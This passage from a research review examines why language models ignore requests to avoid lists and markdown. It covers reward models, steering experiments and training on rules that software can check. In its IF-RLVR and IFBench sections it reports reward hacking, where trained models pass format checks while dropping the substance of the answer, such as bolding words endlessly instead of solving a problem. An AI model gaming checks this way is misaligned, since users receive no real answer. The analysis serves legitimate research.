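The weak scores above come mostly from public reward models, often with around 8 billion parameters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the reward models they use to train their assistants, which may be much better. They could also get better results by using their own strongest models as judges. In the table from Wen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached a correlation of 0.609 when given a checklist of the rules, compared with 0.755 for people.

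Some reward models also have explicit instructions to check formatting. *IRPM* (2026) trains one using a scoring prompt whose criteria include whether the response precisely follows all "constraints, and formatting requirements". But the model combines this with other considerations into a single score from 0 to 10, so a clear, accurate answer in forbidden bullets might still score highly. Checking each rule separately seems to work better. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 when it compared whole answers.

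Poor results on odd rules don't necessarily mean poor results on "no lists". A language model can spot a bulleted list far more easily than it can find every letter u in an essay. Wen and colleagues found that judges were generally better at checking rules about format and numbers than rules about style or situation. The benchmarks could therefore underestimate b for an ordinary formatting ban, perhaps by a lot.

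Inferring an assistant's behaviour from its reward model's benchmark score is also risky. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with reward models whose overall scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from about 50 to 69, and the resulting assistants performed almost equally well on average across nine tasks. That average covers much more than formatting, but it suggests that a mediocre reward model can be good enough for training. Developers can also add rewards from programs that check the rule directly, which would raise b independently of the reward model.

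The assistants' behaviour is probably the best evidence against a very small b at the leading laboratories. In Freeburg's essays, most models that normally used plenty of markdown dropped it completely when told to. Either the penalty in their training was clearly larger than the bonus, or they already obeyed such instructions before reinforcement learning and the bonus was too weak to change that. Both possibilities count against the simplest version of the reward hypothesis, in which the assistant gets a higher reward for ignoring a clear ban. A weaker version could still be true for less explicit instructions and for questions that suit a list, where the penalty may be smaller and the bonus larger.

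## Comparisons with base models and measurements inside the network

Most formatting tests check only whether the forbidden formatting is missing. An answer can pass and still be worse than the one the model would have written with a list. *One Token Away from Collapse* measured this loss of quality with 40 questions that tend to get long, structured answers, such as "How should I prepare for a technical job interview?" The researchers gave a model each question once with no ban, then again with each of eight bans. Six of the bans each covered one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connecting words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists.

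The study tested seven instruction-tuned models, from small open ones to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Three language models compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, in random order, and rated how thoroughly each answer covered the topic. Ten people with graduate training in science or engineering also rated the answers of three small models.

The paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both obeyed the instruction to leave out lists in all 120 replies. This was a harder test than Freeburg's essays because many of the questions invite a list.

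Llama did worse with colons. It broke that ban in about a third of its replies, often by writing headings such as "Step 1:", so here a formatting habit did override an instruction. Yet when told to avoid both commas and colons, Llama obeyed both rules 98.3% of the time, probably because the comma ban led it to write short, plain prose without headings. Banning commas alone cut its average answer from 685 tokens to 297 and removed most of its bold, headers and bullets, though it hadn't been told to avoid them. If a comma ban can remove most of this formatting, Llama's habit is hardly strong enough to outweigh a direct request.

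### What the answers lost

The next table gives the change in thoroughness, as GPT-4o judged it, for the four models with published results for each ban.

| Model | Lists banned | Commas banned | Both banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.8% | −31.0% | −26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −18.4% | −71.0% | −51.0% |
| Mistral 7B | −2.8% | −23.5% | −10.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −15.4% | −42.1% | −26.7% |

Of the eight bans, the list ban lowered answer quality the least in all four models. Adding it to the comma ban even improved the answers, probably because the list ban ended with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", while the comma ban named no alternative. This fits Anthropic's advice to describe the format you want, though the researchers did not test the prose instruction separately.

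The ratings probably exaggerate the harm from losing a list. The researchers told the judges to count "structured explanation" as part of thoroughness, so an answer could lose marks just for being in prose. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, the list ban did not lower their scores, compared with a 12.9% loss when it judged answers side by side. The researchers attribute this gap to the judge having no better answer to compare with. But they had also told the judge to ignore formatting when rating single answers, which could explain much of the gap.

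Counting facts avoids some of these problems. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o split each unrestricted answer into 11 to 20 factual claims and checked which ones also appeared in the list-free answer. Averaged over the three small models, the list-free answers were 89% as long as the unrestricted ones but contained only 58% of the claims. Mistral's list-free answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones but contained only 59% of the claims.

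The count lacks a baseline, so it can't show how many of the missing claims, about two in five, were lost because of the list ban. The models' word choice was partly random, so two unrestricted answers to the same question would also have differed, and the paper does not report by how much. If such answers shared 75% of their claims, the ban would account for a drop of 17 points, not 42. The count also excludes new facts, and Mistral's longer answers must have contained something in place of the missing claims.

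The human ratings are better evidence that some of the loss was real. Across all eight bans, raters found the restricted answers 17% less thorough for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, and marked them down more for missing information than for poor readability. There is no separate figure for lists, though, and the comma bans may account for much of the drop.

### Base models under the same bans

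The researchers repeated the experiment on the base versions of the three small models. Thoroughness fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. GPT-4o chose the unrestricted answer in 45% to 59% of the pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the tuned versions. Under the list ban, the base versions of Llama and Qwen improved by 12% and 16%.

*One Token Away from Collapse* concludes that instruction tuning creates the weakness by teaching a model to give good answers in only a few familiar forms. This is plausible, but the paper does not report how often the base models obeyed, and a ban on lists does not lower a model's score if the model ignores it. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unrestricted answers scored around 6 out of 10, while those of the tuned models scored between 8 and 9. For Mistral, the list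 ban hurt the base version slightly more than the tuned one.

"Familiar forms" also has to mean more than layout. Banning the word "the" did more damage than banning lists in all three tuned models. Telling Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" cut its answers from 448 words to 113. In Freeburg's comparison, tuning reduced Llama's use of markdown.

A second control tested whether the tuned models could write a full answer under a ban. The researchers let each model answer freely, then told it to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Answers written under the ban from the start were 49% of the normal length for Llama, 52% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen. The rewritten answers were 96%, 91% and 59%. The models could therefore write much longer answers under the ban than they did at the first attempt, and the researchers call this shortfall a failure of planning.

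The researchers did not try this with the list ban. The rewritten answer they print, about vaccines, still has numbered steps and bold headings. Removing "the" can be done word by word, but turning seven numbered steps into good paragraphs means reorganising them. A developer could still try it if the application can wait for a second draft before showing the user anything.

None of this shows that reward learning is responsible. A model that had only imitated example answers full of headings and bullets could also struggle to write differently. To separate the effects of imitation and reward learning, researchers would have to test one model with the bans after instruction tuning and again after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B, one of the seven models, would suit this test because its training is fully open. Most of the seven models are also small or old. Size alone did not help, since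 Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Llama 3.1 8B, but newer training might help.

### Predicting the length before the first word

If the tuned models plan a short answer, there should be signs of it before they write anything. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers to see whether they carry a particular piece of information. A probe for the length of the coming answer has this form:

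predicted length = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

The h's are the activations at the last token of the prompt. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant c to fit some of the examples, then test the formula on the rest. They score it with R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average length:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared errors ÷ squared errors from guessing the average)

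A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A negative score means the probe does worse than guessing the average.

Halfway through the network, R² was 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen. The researchers take this as evidence that the models settle on a short answer in advance. They also note that R² was higher in the models that lost more under the bans.

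Another possible explanation is that the probe was partly detecting whether the prompt contained a ban. The test used 40 questions in three versions: with no restriction, with commas banned and with "the" banned. The bans shortened the answers so much that the probe could predict a good deal of the length by detecting one. This would work best for Qwen, whose restricted answers shrank the most, which would also explain why R² rose with the damage. R² was already 0.77 at Qwen's first layer, before the network had done much processing. A better test would compare only prompts with the same ban, and would include the ban on lists.

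The probes failed on the base models, with an R² of −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen, and the researchers concluded that tuning introduced the pattern. But they had only 30 samples for each base model, compared with 120 for each tuned one, and a formula with so many weights can easily go wrong on so few. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained slightly more flexible probes on ordinary requests. The probes' length predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths in tuned models, and more weakly but still positively in base models. Both results can be right, because predictions can correlate with the real values and still be far too high or too low. But tuning probably strengthened something already present in the base models.

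Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Most of the tuned models did this badly, even though a probe could do it well.

### Opposing instructions about format

A stronger test of a formatting habit is to give the model two incompatible instructions and see which one it follows. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 such pairs, including numbered sections against flowing prose, JSON against markdown, and nested bullets against paragraphs. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

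When only one instruction was present, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two instructions conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in 10% of replies, while the highest rate for any model was 96%.

Each format appeared on each side equally often, so a model that always chose its favourite format out of habit would follow the system prompt 50% of the time. The two models followed it 10% and 96% of the time, too far from 50% for habit to have decided most of the conflicts. Both chose mainly according to which side requested the format.

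This does not rule out a strong preference in a few of the pairs. The paper shows each pair's result only as a shade of colour, so it gives no exact value for numbered sections against prose.

Putting an instruction in the system prompt does not always make a model more likely to follow it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both conflicting instructions in the user's message and counted how often the model followed the first one. When they moved that instruction to the system prompt, Gemma 4 31B followed it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. A developer who writes "plain text only" in the system prompt may therefore get very different results from two models when a user asks for headings.

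Preferences do show up in other kinds of conflict. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on opposing instructions about language, capital letters, length and keywords. To measure a preference, they put both instructions in the user's message, varied the order, and calculated

bias = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that follow each instruction. A bias of 0 means no preference, while 1 or −1 means that one instruction always wins. Several of the models strongly favoured one side whoever asked for it. None of the pairs involved lists, but the same calculation for "use bullets" and "write in paragraphs" would measure the strength of the learned default quite directly.

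The models seldom acknowledged the conflict, doing so in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies, depending on the model. When a hidden rule overrides a user's instruction not to use lists, the user will usually see a list with no explanation.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then used probes to predict, before the reply began, which side would win. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested a baseline of the kind the length probes needed, which used only the pair of instructions, their wording and which side gave which. It was right 80% of the time, so the activations added 17 points. The gain was 20 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 16 for gpt-oss-20b.

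### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) applies this technique to instructions such as "use lowercase only". For each request, the researchers subtracted the activations without the instruction from those with it. They averaged the differences to get a steering vector, which they added to the activations as the model answered new requests.

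The steering tests used four small models and formatting rules, such as those about JSON, capitals, quotation marks and highlighting. When the prompt left out the rule, steering raised how often the models followed it from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt included the rule, the models already followed it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of the four. Steering usually lowered answer quality slightly, and a few answers became nonsensical or repetitive.

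Vectors from two tuned Gemma models also worked on their base versions, and for the smaller model they worked better than vectors from the base version itself. Base models therefore seem to have some of the mechanisms for following a format, even if a written instruction does not reliably activate them.

Bans were harder to enforce, because a vector made from "do not use this word" made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word had the intended effect. The equivalent for "no lists" would be to subtract a vector for bullets.

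Adding bullets with steering is easy. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 style features, and the one for bullets was among the ten that worked best on both of their models. They suggest that steering works best toward styles that models already tend to use. However, a vector for headers lost much of its effect when the models summarised real documents, and combining several vectors weakened them all.

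Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward the system prompt in four of their conflicts between system prompt and user. Excluding broken replies, the share of replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The share reached 97% when the system prompt asked for bullets and the user asked for a numbered list, but in that case steering only replaced one kind of list with another.

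The JSON results are more relevant to unwanted formatting. With steering, the model answered in plain English 85% of the time when the system prompt asked for plain English and the user wanted JSON. When the system prompt asked for JSON and the user wanted plain English, steering had almost no effect. The vector may therefore have pushed the model partly toward plain English, and not only toward obeying the system prompt.

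Some replies also counted as successes without following the instruction. Llama was told to use the present tense in answering a question about saving money, and the steered reply began, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The program passed this reply because it contained no past tense. A good probe did not guarantee a good steering vector either, since the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience only to 15.6%.

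### Making the instruction count for more

Other methods leave the instruction in the prompt and increase its influence on the answer, but this can make the answer less accurate. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems with a formatting rule attached. An older method called PASTA, at its better setting, raised compliance with the rule from 79.2% to 98.9%, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 62.7%.

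Their own method steers the model at each token to make the instruction more prominent. It accepts the new token only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of its own top choice. Otherwise it weakens the steering and tries again. With this method, the model followed the instruction 99.1% of the time and answered correctly 86.9% of the time. But putting a few worked examples in the prompt did just as well, with 98.9% and 87.1%, and a developer can do that without access to the model's activations.

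*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the conflicts from Geng and colleagues. It strengthened the contribution of the system prompt's instruction inside the network and weakened the contribution of the user's. Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%, whereas adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the prompt had raised it only to 10.8%. The model was already able to follow the system prompt's instruction, and the intervention changed how much weight that instruction had relative to the user's.

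A cruder version, which strengthened the whole system prompt and weakened the user's whole message, also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1% to 57.6%. If the system prompt asks for headers and the user's message says "no lists, please", this kind of steering could itself make the model ignore the user's formatting request. The software would have to strengthen the user's request instead.

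None of these experiments tested whether steering keeps lists out of a long conversation. DIAL's results over ten turns suggest that a continuous intervention can hold off drift, but the instructions it tested were about content, not layout.

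## Training on formatting rules that software can check

Developers can train a model directly on formatting rules, and a short program can compute the reward for many of those rules. If the score comes only from the program, a reward model's bias toward bullets cannot affect it.

This Python function checks one such verifiable constraint, "use no markdown":

```python
import re

def no_markdown(answer):
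    forbidden = [
        r"^#{1,6} ",      # a header
        r"^ *[-*+] ",     # a bullet
        r"^ *\d+\. ",     # a numbered item
        r"\*\*.+?\*\*",   # bold text
    ]
    return not any(re.search(p, answer, re.MULTILINE) for p in forbidden)
```

The function returns True if it finds no header, bullet, numbered item or bold text. It can fail text that follows the rule and pass text that breaks it. Suppose the user who is moving to Lisbon asks for a plain-text email to a landlord, and the draft ends with "- Ana" on a line of its own. The function counts the sign-off as a bullet and fails the email. But it passes an answer containing `__passport__`, which markdown displays as bold, because it only checks for asterisks.

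A list made with the character • also passes, which is correct if the rule is "no markdown" but an error if the rule is "no lists". Such errors do more damage in training than in a test. If a model occasionally writes • lists and gets the full reward for them, training will make them more common, even for users who asked for no lists.

### From IFEval to IFBench

Researchers first used these programs to test models. Human raters were slow and expensive, and language models were unreliable judges, so Zhou, Lu and colleagues built a test called IFEval, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They chose 25 types of rule that software could check and attached one to three of them to each request. They used a language model to find illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand. GPT-4 followed all the rules in 76.9% of the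 prompts.

Within two years, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that most models had overfitted to the 25 rules. They wrote 58 new rules and attached them to requests from real chatbot users, making a 300-prompt test called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

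The team wrote another 29 rules for training, called IFTrain, and used them in IF-RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning in which programs check whether the model followed its instructions. The Allen Institute for AI had already used rewards of this kind in 2024 to train Tülu 3, an open model.

### How IF-RLVR works

Training starts with an ordinary request from the Tülu 3 data. Software adds one or more rules from IFEval and IFTrain, up to six in some runs, and avoids contradictory pairs. The model then writes 16 answers to the same prompt. Its word choice is partly random, so some answers follow more of the rules than others.

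Programs check every rule in every answer, and the answer's reward is the sum

reward = v₁ × m₁ × w₁ + v₂ × m₂ × w₂ + …

Here v₁ is 1 if the answer follows the first rule and 0 if it doesn't. The multiplier m₁ and the weight w₁ let developers make some rules count for more.

The last step updates the model with GRPO, a method that compares each answer with the others in its group. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a simple version that subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If the only rule is "no markdown" and 4 of the 16 answers follow it, the average is 0.25, so those four get +0.75 and the other twelve get −0.25. The update then makes answers that follow the rule more likely and answers that break it less likely.

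Comparing each answer's score with the average of all 16 works poorly for rules that the model nearly always follows. When all 16 answers obey the rule, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from them. If a model breaks a markdown ban 2% of the time, all 16 answers will obey it 72% of the time.

Some developers also remove easy prompts before training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, drops a prompt if the model passes more than 80% of eight attempts. This filter would almost certainly remove a prompt that the model gets right 98% of the time. A markdown ban could stay in the training data if the same prompt contained a harder rule, but this kind of training is poorly suited to removing the rare slips that add up over a long conversation.

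### Gains and costs

Pyatkin and colleagues' main example is a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already gone through direct preference optimisation.

| Test | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, format rules only | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |

The model improved on IFBench's format rules, which is encouraging because it had not trained on them. But this is only weak evidence that a model will leave out bullets when a user asks, because the rules require things such as ending every sentence with an emoji, putting each word on a new line and nesting brackets five levels deep.

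In another experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues removed IFEval's format rules from the training data, and the overall IFEval score barely dropped. Practice with other rules may carry over to formatting, but the model already scored 94.2% on the format rules before IF-RLVR, so it had little room to improve.

Training carried over less well to new numbers. For example, when a rule limited the number of sentences, a model trained only on limits from 20 to 40 did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on the full range. Similarly, learning to write exactly three or five bullets might teach a model little about avoiding bullets altogether.

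The last row of the table shows that the trained model did much worse on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests. One prompt gave the trained model a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, along with rules requiring at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, over and over, and never attempted the problem.

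This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developers wanted. The rules set a minimum amount of highlighting but no maximum, so the model lost no reward by putting every word in bold.

### Adding a reward model

To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back a reward model. Let V be the reward from the programs and S the reward model's score. The final reward F is:

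| Condition | Final reward F |
|---|---|
| V is above 0 and S is above 7 | V + 1 |
| V is above 0 and S is 7 or less | V − 0.5 |
| V is 0 or less | V |

The threshold of 7 was close to the reward model's average score. After 1,100 training steps, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. This run used 8 answers per prompt instead of 16, which may explain some of the difference.

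The formula also gives the reward model's taste for formatting a way back into training. Suppose the reward model gives a prose answer a 6 and a bulleted answer an 8, and each rule is worth one point:

| Rules in the request | Prose answer | Bulleted answer |
|---|---|---|
| "No lists" | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| "No lists" and "mention the deposit" | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

With one rule, the prose answer always scores higher. With two, the bulleted answer can score higher despite breaking a rule, because the reward model can put it 1.5 points ahead, while breaking the rule loses it only 1. Training with this formula could therefore teach a model to ignore a ban on lists when the request also contains other rules. *Olmo 3* and *Rufus-Air* both prevent this with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives no credit unless the answer follows every rule.

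### Rules that demand formatting

IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench contain 112 rules between them. Seven demand markdown, and none bans headers, bullets or bold outright.

| Set | Rules | Demand markdown | Forbid headers, bullets or bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| IFTrain | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| IFBench | 58 | 2 | 0 |

The three IFEval rules require an exact number of markdown bullets, a minimum number of highlighted sections, and paragraphs separated by a markdown dividing line. Both IFTrain rules require the same dividing line. Two IFBench rules require bullets marked with asterisks. One of them, misleadingly named "no_bullets_bullets", requires at least two sentences followed by at least two bullets. Another IFBench rule replaces the bullet mark with a different symbol, so the answer is still a list.

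The count leaves out rules that ask for structure without markdown, such as a title in double angle brackets, and rules that happen to prevent some formatting. For example, a ban on full stops prevents numbered items written as "1." but still allows bullets.

A model that trains on IFEval and IFTrain therefore practises adding markdown when someone asks for it, but gets no direct practice at leaving it out. It does practise leaving out other things, including commas, exclamation marks and particular words. This practice might carry over to bullets, although a list is harder to remove than a comma.

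The scoring can also hide failures. Li and colleagues used the loose scoring from IFEval, which checks eight versions of each answer, made by removing every combination of markup, the first line and the last line, including none. The answer passes if any version follows the rule. Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring because a model told to end an email with an exact phrase might put the phrase in bold, and a simple comparison would then mark the answer wrong.

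Under a markdown ban, an answer with stray bold would still pass loose scoring. If the program deleted every asterisk, a list that used asterisks as bullets could pass too. Both would fail strict scoring. Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can pass answers that break a rule, and they recommend it only as a complement to strict scoring.

### Training on a rewrite

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on short conversations in which the user asks for something, the assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that follows a rule. The programs check only the rewrite.

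This trains a model to follow the instructions in the latest message. It doesn't reward the model for still following the rule one reply later, which the Lisbon assistant failed to do.

Rewriting an answer to fit a rule also seems to be easier than following the rule from the start. After training on single requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on IFBench when the rule came with the request and 71.7% when it had to rewrite an existing answer. Training only on rewrites lowered these scores to 34.7% and 68.6%. Training on a mixture of the two worked best, with scores of 54.8% and 72.9%.

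These results also support using the checker outside training. Where the delay is acceptable, an application can run the checker on each finished answer and ask the model to rewrite any that contain markdown. *Semantic Gravity Wells* similarly suggests filtering the finished text for words that are very hard to stop a model from using.

### Programs and model judges together

Many reasonable requests about form, such as a ban on clipped sentences that read like a list, are hard to check with code. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to check rules about length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. The programs and the model each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two.

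In the first test, the judges had to pick which of two answers followed the instructions better. Programs alone were right 60.6% of the time when the worse answer broke a rule about length, format or keywords, and 13.2% of the time when it broke one about style or content. QwQ alone was right 31.5% and 48.1% of the time. (Guessing would normally score 50%, so the test presumably counts a tie as an error.) Using programs for the first kind of rule and QwQ for the second gave 61.3% and 48.1%. QwQ was particularly bad at judging length and keywords, so it would probably do better on rules about bulleted lists.

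The training rules are also more natural than IFTrain's. Peng and colleagues took about 25,000 existing requests with good answers, used a Llama model to identify which constraints each answer already satisfied, and added those constraints to the request. For example, a good answer in prose could produce a rule such as "write in paragraphs", which would suit the question. The final set has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

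Training with this reward raised an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2. IF-RLVR had lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score of the version Pyatkin and colleagues used, but the early version had not yet gone through preference training, so it had far more room to improve. The other model that Peng and colleagues trained fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The mixed reward may do less harm than a reward from programs alone, but these two studies aren't enough to tell.

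### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning models in Olmo 3, its open model family, partly through reinforcement learning on 30,186 prompts with rules that software can check. These made up 29% of the prompts used in that stage. The rest covered mathematics, coding and general chat, and a language model judged the chat answers.

The developers used the mixture partly to avoid the problem Pyatkin and colleagues had found. When they trained on IFEval-style rules alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. With the full mixture, IFEval scores improved about as much and AlpacaEval scores stayed high. But the AlpacaEval score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct still fell from 69.7 to 59.8 during reinforcement learning. The mathematics and coding tasks could also have caused that drop.

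Olmo 3 also offers a rough test of whether preference training damages obedience, since its developers published IFBench scores after each stage.

| Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Think 32B | 37 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

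Preference training slightly lowered the IFBench scores of the two reasoning models and raised those of the other two, so there is no consistent drop for the reward hypothesis to explain. These results are a limited test of that hypothesis, however. The reasoning models' preference data paired answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, so it did not directly measure what people like. IFBench also includes no instructions that ban bullets.

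For the Instruct models, the developers added 10,000 multi-turn preference prompts. They created the earlier turns from follow-up requests, related questions and paraphrases, and the two answers compared in each example differed only in the last turn. This data helps a model handle a conversation, but it isn't designed to teach the model that an early instruction still applies later.

### A markdown benchmark that rewards markdown

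*FMBench* (Wang, Zhou and Ding, 2026) covers markdown more directly than IFEval does, but its tasks require formatting, which is the opposite of what a user who wants plain text is asking for. Models must reorganise a document into a specified arrangement of sections, lists, tables and quotations without changing its content. Of the benchmark's 1,100 documents, 800 are for training.

The reward adds a score for meaning to a score for structure. To calculate the structure score, a language model summarises both the answer and a reference document, and another program measures how similar the summaries are. This is a strange way to measure layout, because a summary may not show whether the original had headers or bullets. An answer with all its markdown removed might score almost as well.

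The structure scores hardly changed. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate good examples and then applying reinforcement learning moved its score from 0.9700 to 0.9708. OpenPangu-7B's score went from 0.9712 to 0.9710. Wang and colleagues recommend rewards that run real checks on the markdown and depend on the layout the user requested. Such a reward could penalise even a perfectly formed list when the user had asked for prose.

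### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B reached 68.1% after a longer run of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had. In 2026 the model in *Rufus-Air* reached 77.8% after its instruction-following stage, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 83.13%.

A model can score high on these checks and still give bad answers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three strong language models rate how well current models answered the requests in IFBench, ignoring whether they followed the rules. Models that followed more of the rules tended to give worse answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request without a rule, it wrote a good explanation that got an average rating of 9.33 out of 10. When the rule "include exactly five numbers" was added, its whole answer was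 "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but got a rating of 2.

Yoon and colleagues then ran IF-RLVR on five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When one user asked for a list defining four musical terms, with "!?!?" in place of bullets, the trained model put "!?!?" before each term but left out the definitions.

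The team's alternative, CALIF, checks whether an answer still looks like an answer to the request. Before training, the model writes one answer with the rules and one without them. The software then removes the rules from the prompt and calculates how probable each answer is:

ℓ = average of log(probability of each token, given the request and the earlier tokens)

The value is ℓ₀ for the answer written under the rules and ℓ₁ for the unrestricted answer, and ℓ₁ is usually higher. During training, a new answer with a value between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ gets a bonus of 0.1 if it follows at least one rule. An answer below ℓ₀ gets only the programs' reward. An answer above ℓ₁ gets no reward, because a model can also raise ℓ by writing predictable, repetitive text. When the researchers rewarded one small model directly for raising ℓ, its average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and its quality rating fell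 by half.

CALIF raised the average IFBench score to 34.64 and kept quality at 4.59. IF-RLVR raised the score more but lowered quality. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well than CALIF. In the same small model, the penalty that preserved quality raised the IFBench score by only 0.78 points.

CALIF's bonus is also too small to make up for a forbidden list. The reward from the checking programs is the average over at most five rules, so breaking one lowers it by at least 0.2, twice the bonus. However, ordinary IF-RLVR did better than CALIF on the format questions of a separate benchmark in four of the five set-ups, so a developer who cares only about format might prefer this cruder method.

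*Nemotron-Cascade 2* trains instruction-following first because this stage can lower scores on tests of human preference, and later stages can raise those scores again. The later training with a reward model had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. This is some evidence that training with a reward model does not necessarily undo instruction-following, though again the rules involved were not bans on lists.

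### Training on instructions that should last

Wen and colleagues found that model judges get worse in long conversations, but a program is as accurate at turn 50 as at turn 1, provided that something records which rules still apply. Under the reward hypothesis, using a program would mean that the penalty for a forbidden list no longer shrinks as the conversation grows.

Training on single requests may not be enough to stop drift. Peng and colleagues tested their models on Multi-IF, a three-turn benchmark. Tülu 3's score fell from 67.3% in the first turn to 40.3% in the third before training, and from 79.4% to 54.0% after it. Training raised the score in every turn, but the decline shrank only from 27 points to 25.4. For the other model they trained, the decline grew by a point.

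*Rufus-Air* adds 13,000 conversations, averaging about six turns, to its single requests. A language model plays a user who tries to make the assistant fail by piling up instructions, changing them and introducing distractions. Some conversations begin with a system prompt that the assistant must obey throughout, even when the user challenges it. Programs check what they can in the final reply, and a language model checks the rest. This training stage used both kinds of data and raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, from 31.1% to 55.8%. The gain therefore can't be credited to the conversations alone. The conversations are also much shorter than the fifty turns over which Canaverde and colleagues measured a decline.

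The training in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is closer to the Lisbon problem. Its simulated conversations teach the model to keep a standing instruction, apply a conditional one only when the condition holds, combine a lasting rule with a one-turn request, and replace an old rule with a new one. The software records which constraints are active on the final turn. A user who says "No lists" and then asks what to bring to a viewing would fit the first of these skills well.

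A model can also keep following an instruction after the user withdraws it. *StateWise* (2026) trains models on conversations in which the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules. For comparison, it also trains a model on single requests with checkable rules. That model followed earlier instructions better, which suggests that even this simpler training can reduce drift, but it also went back more often to rules the user had withdrawn. A user who bans lists and later changes their mind might then have trouble getting one.
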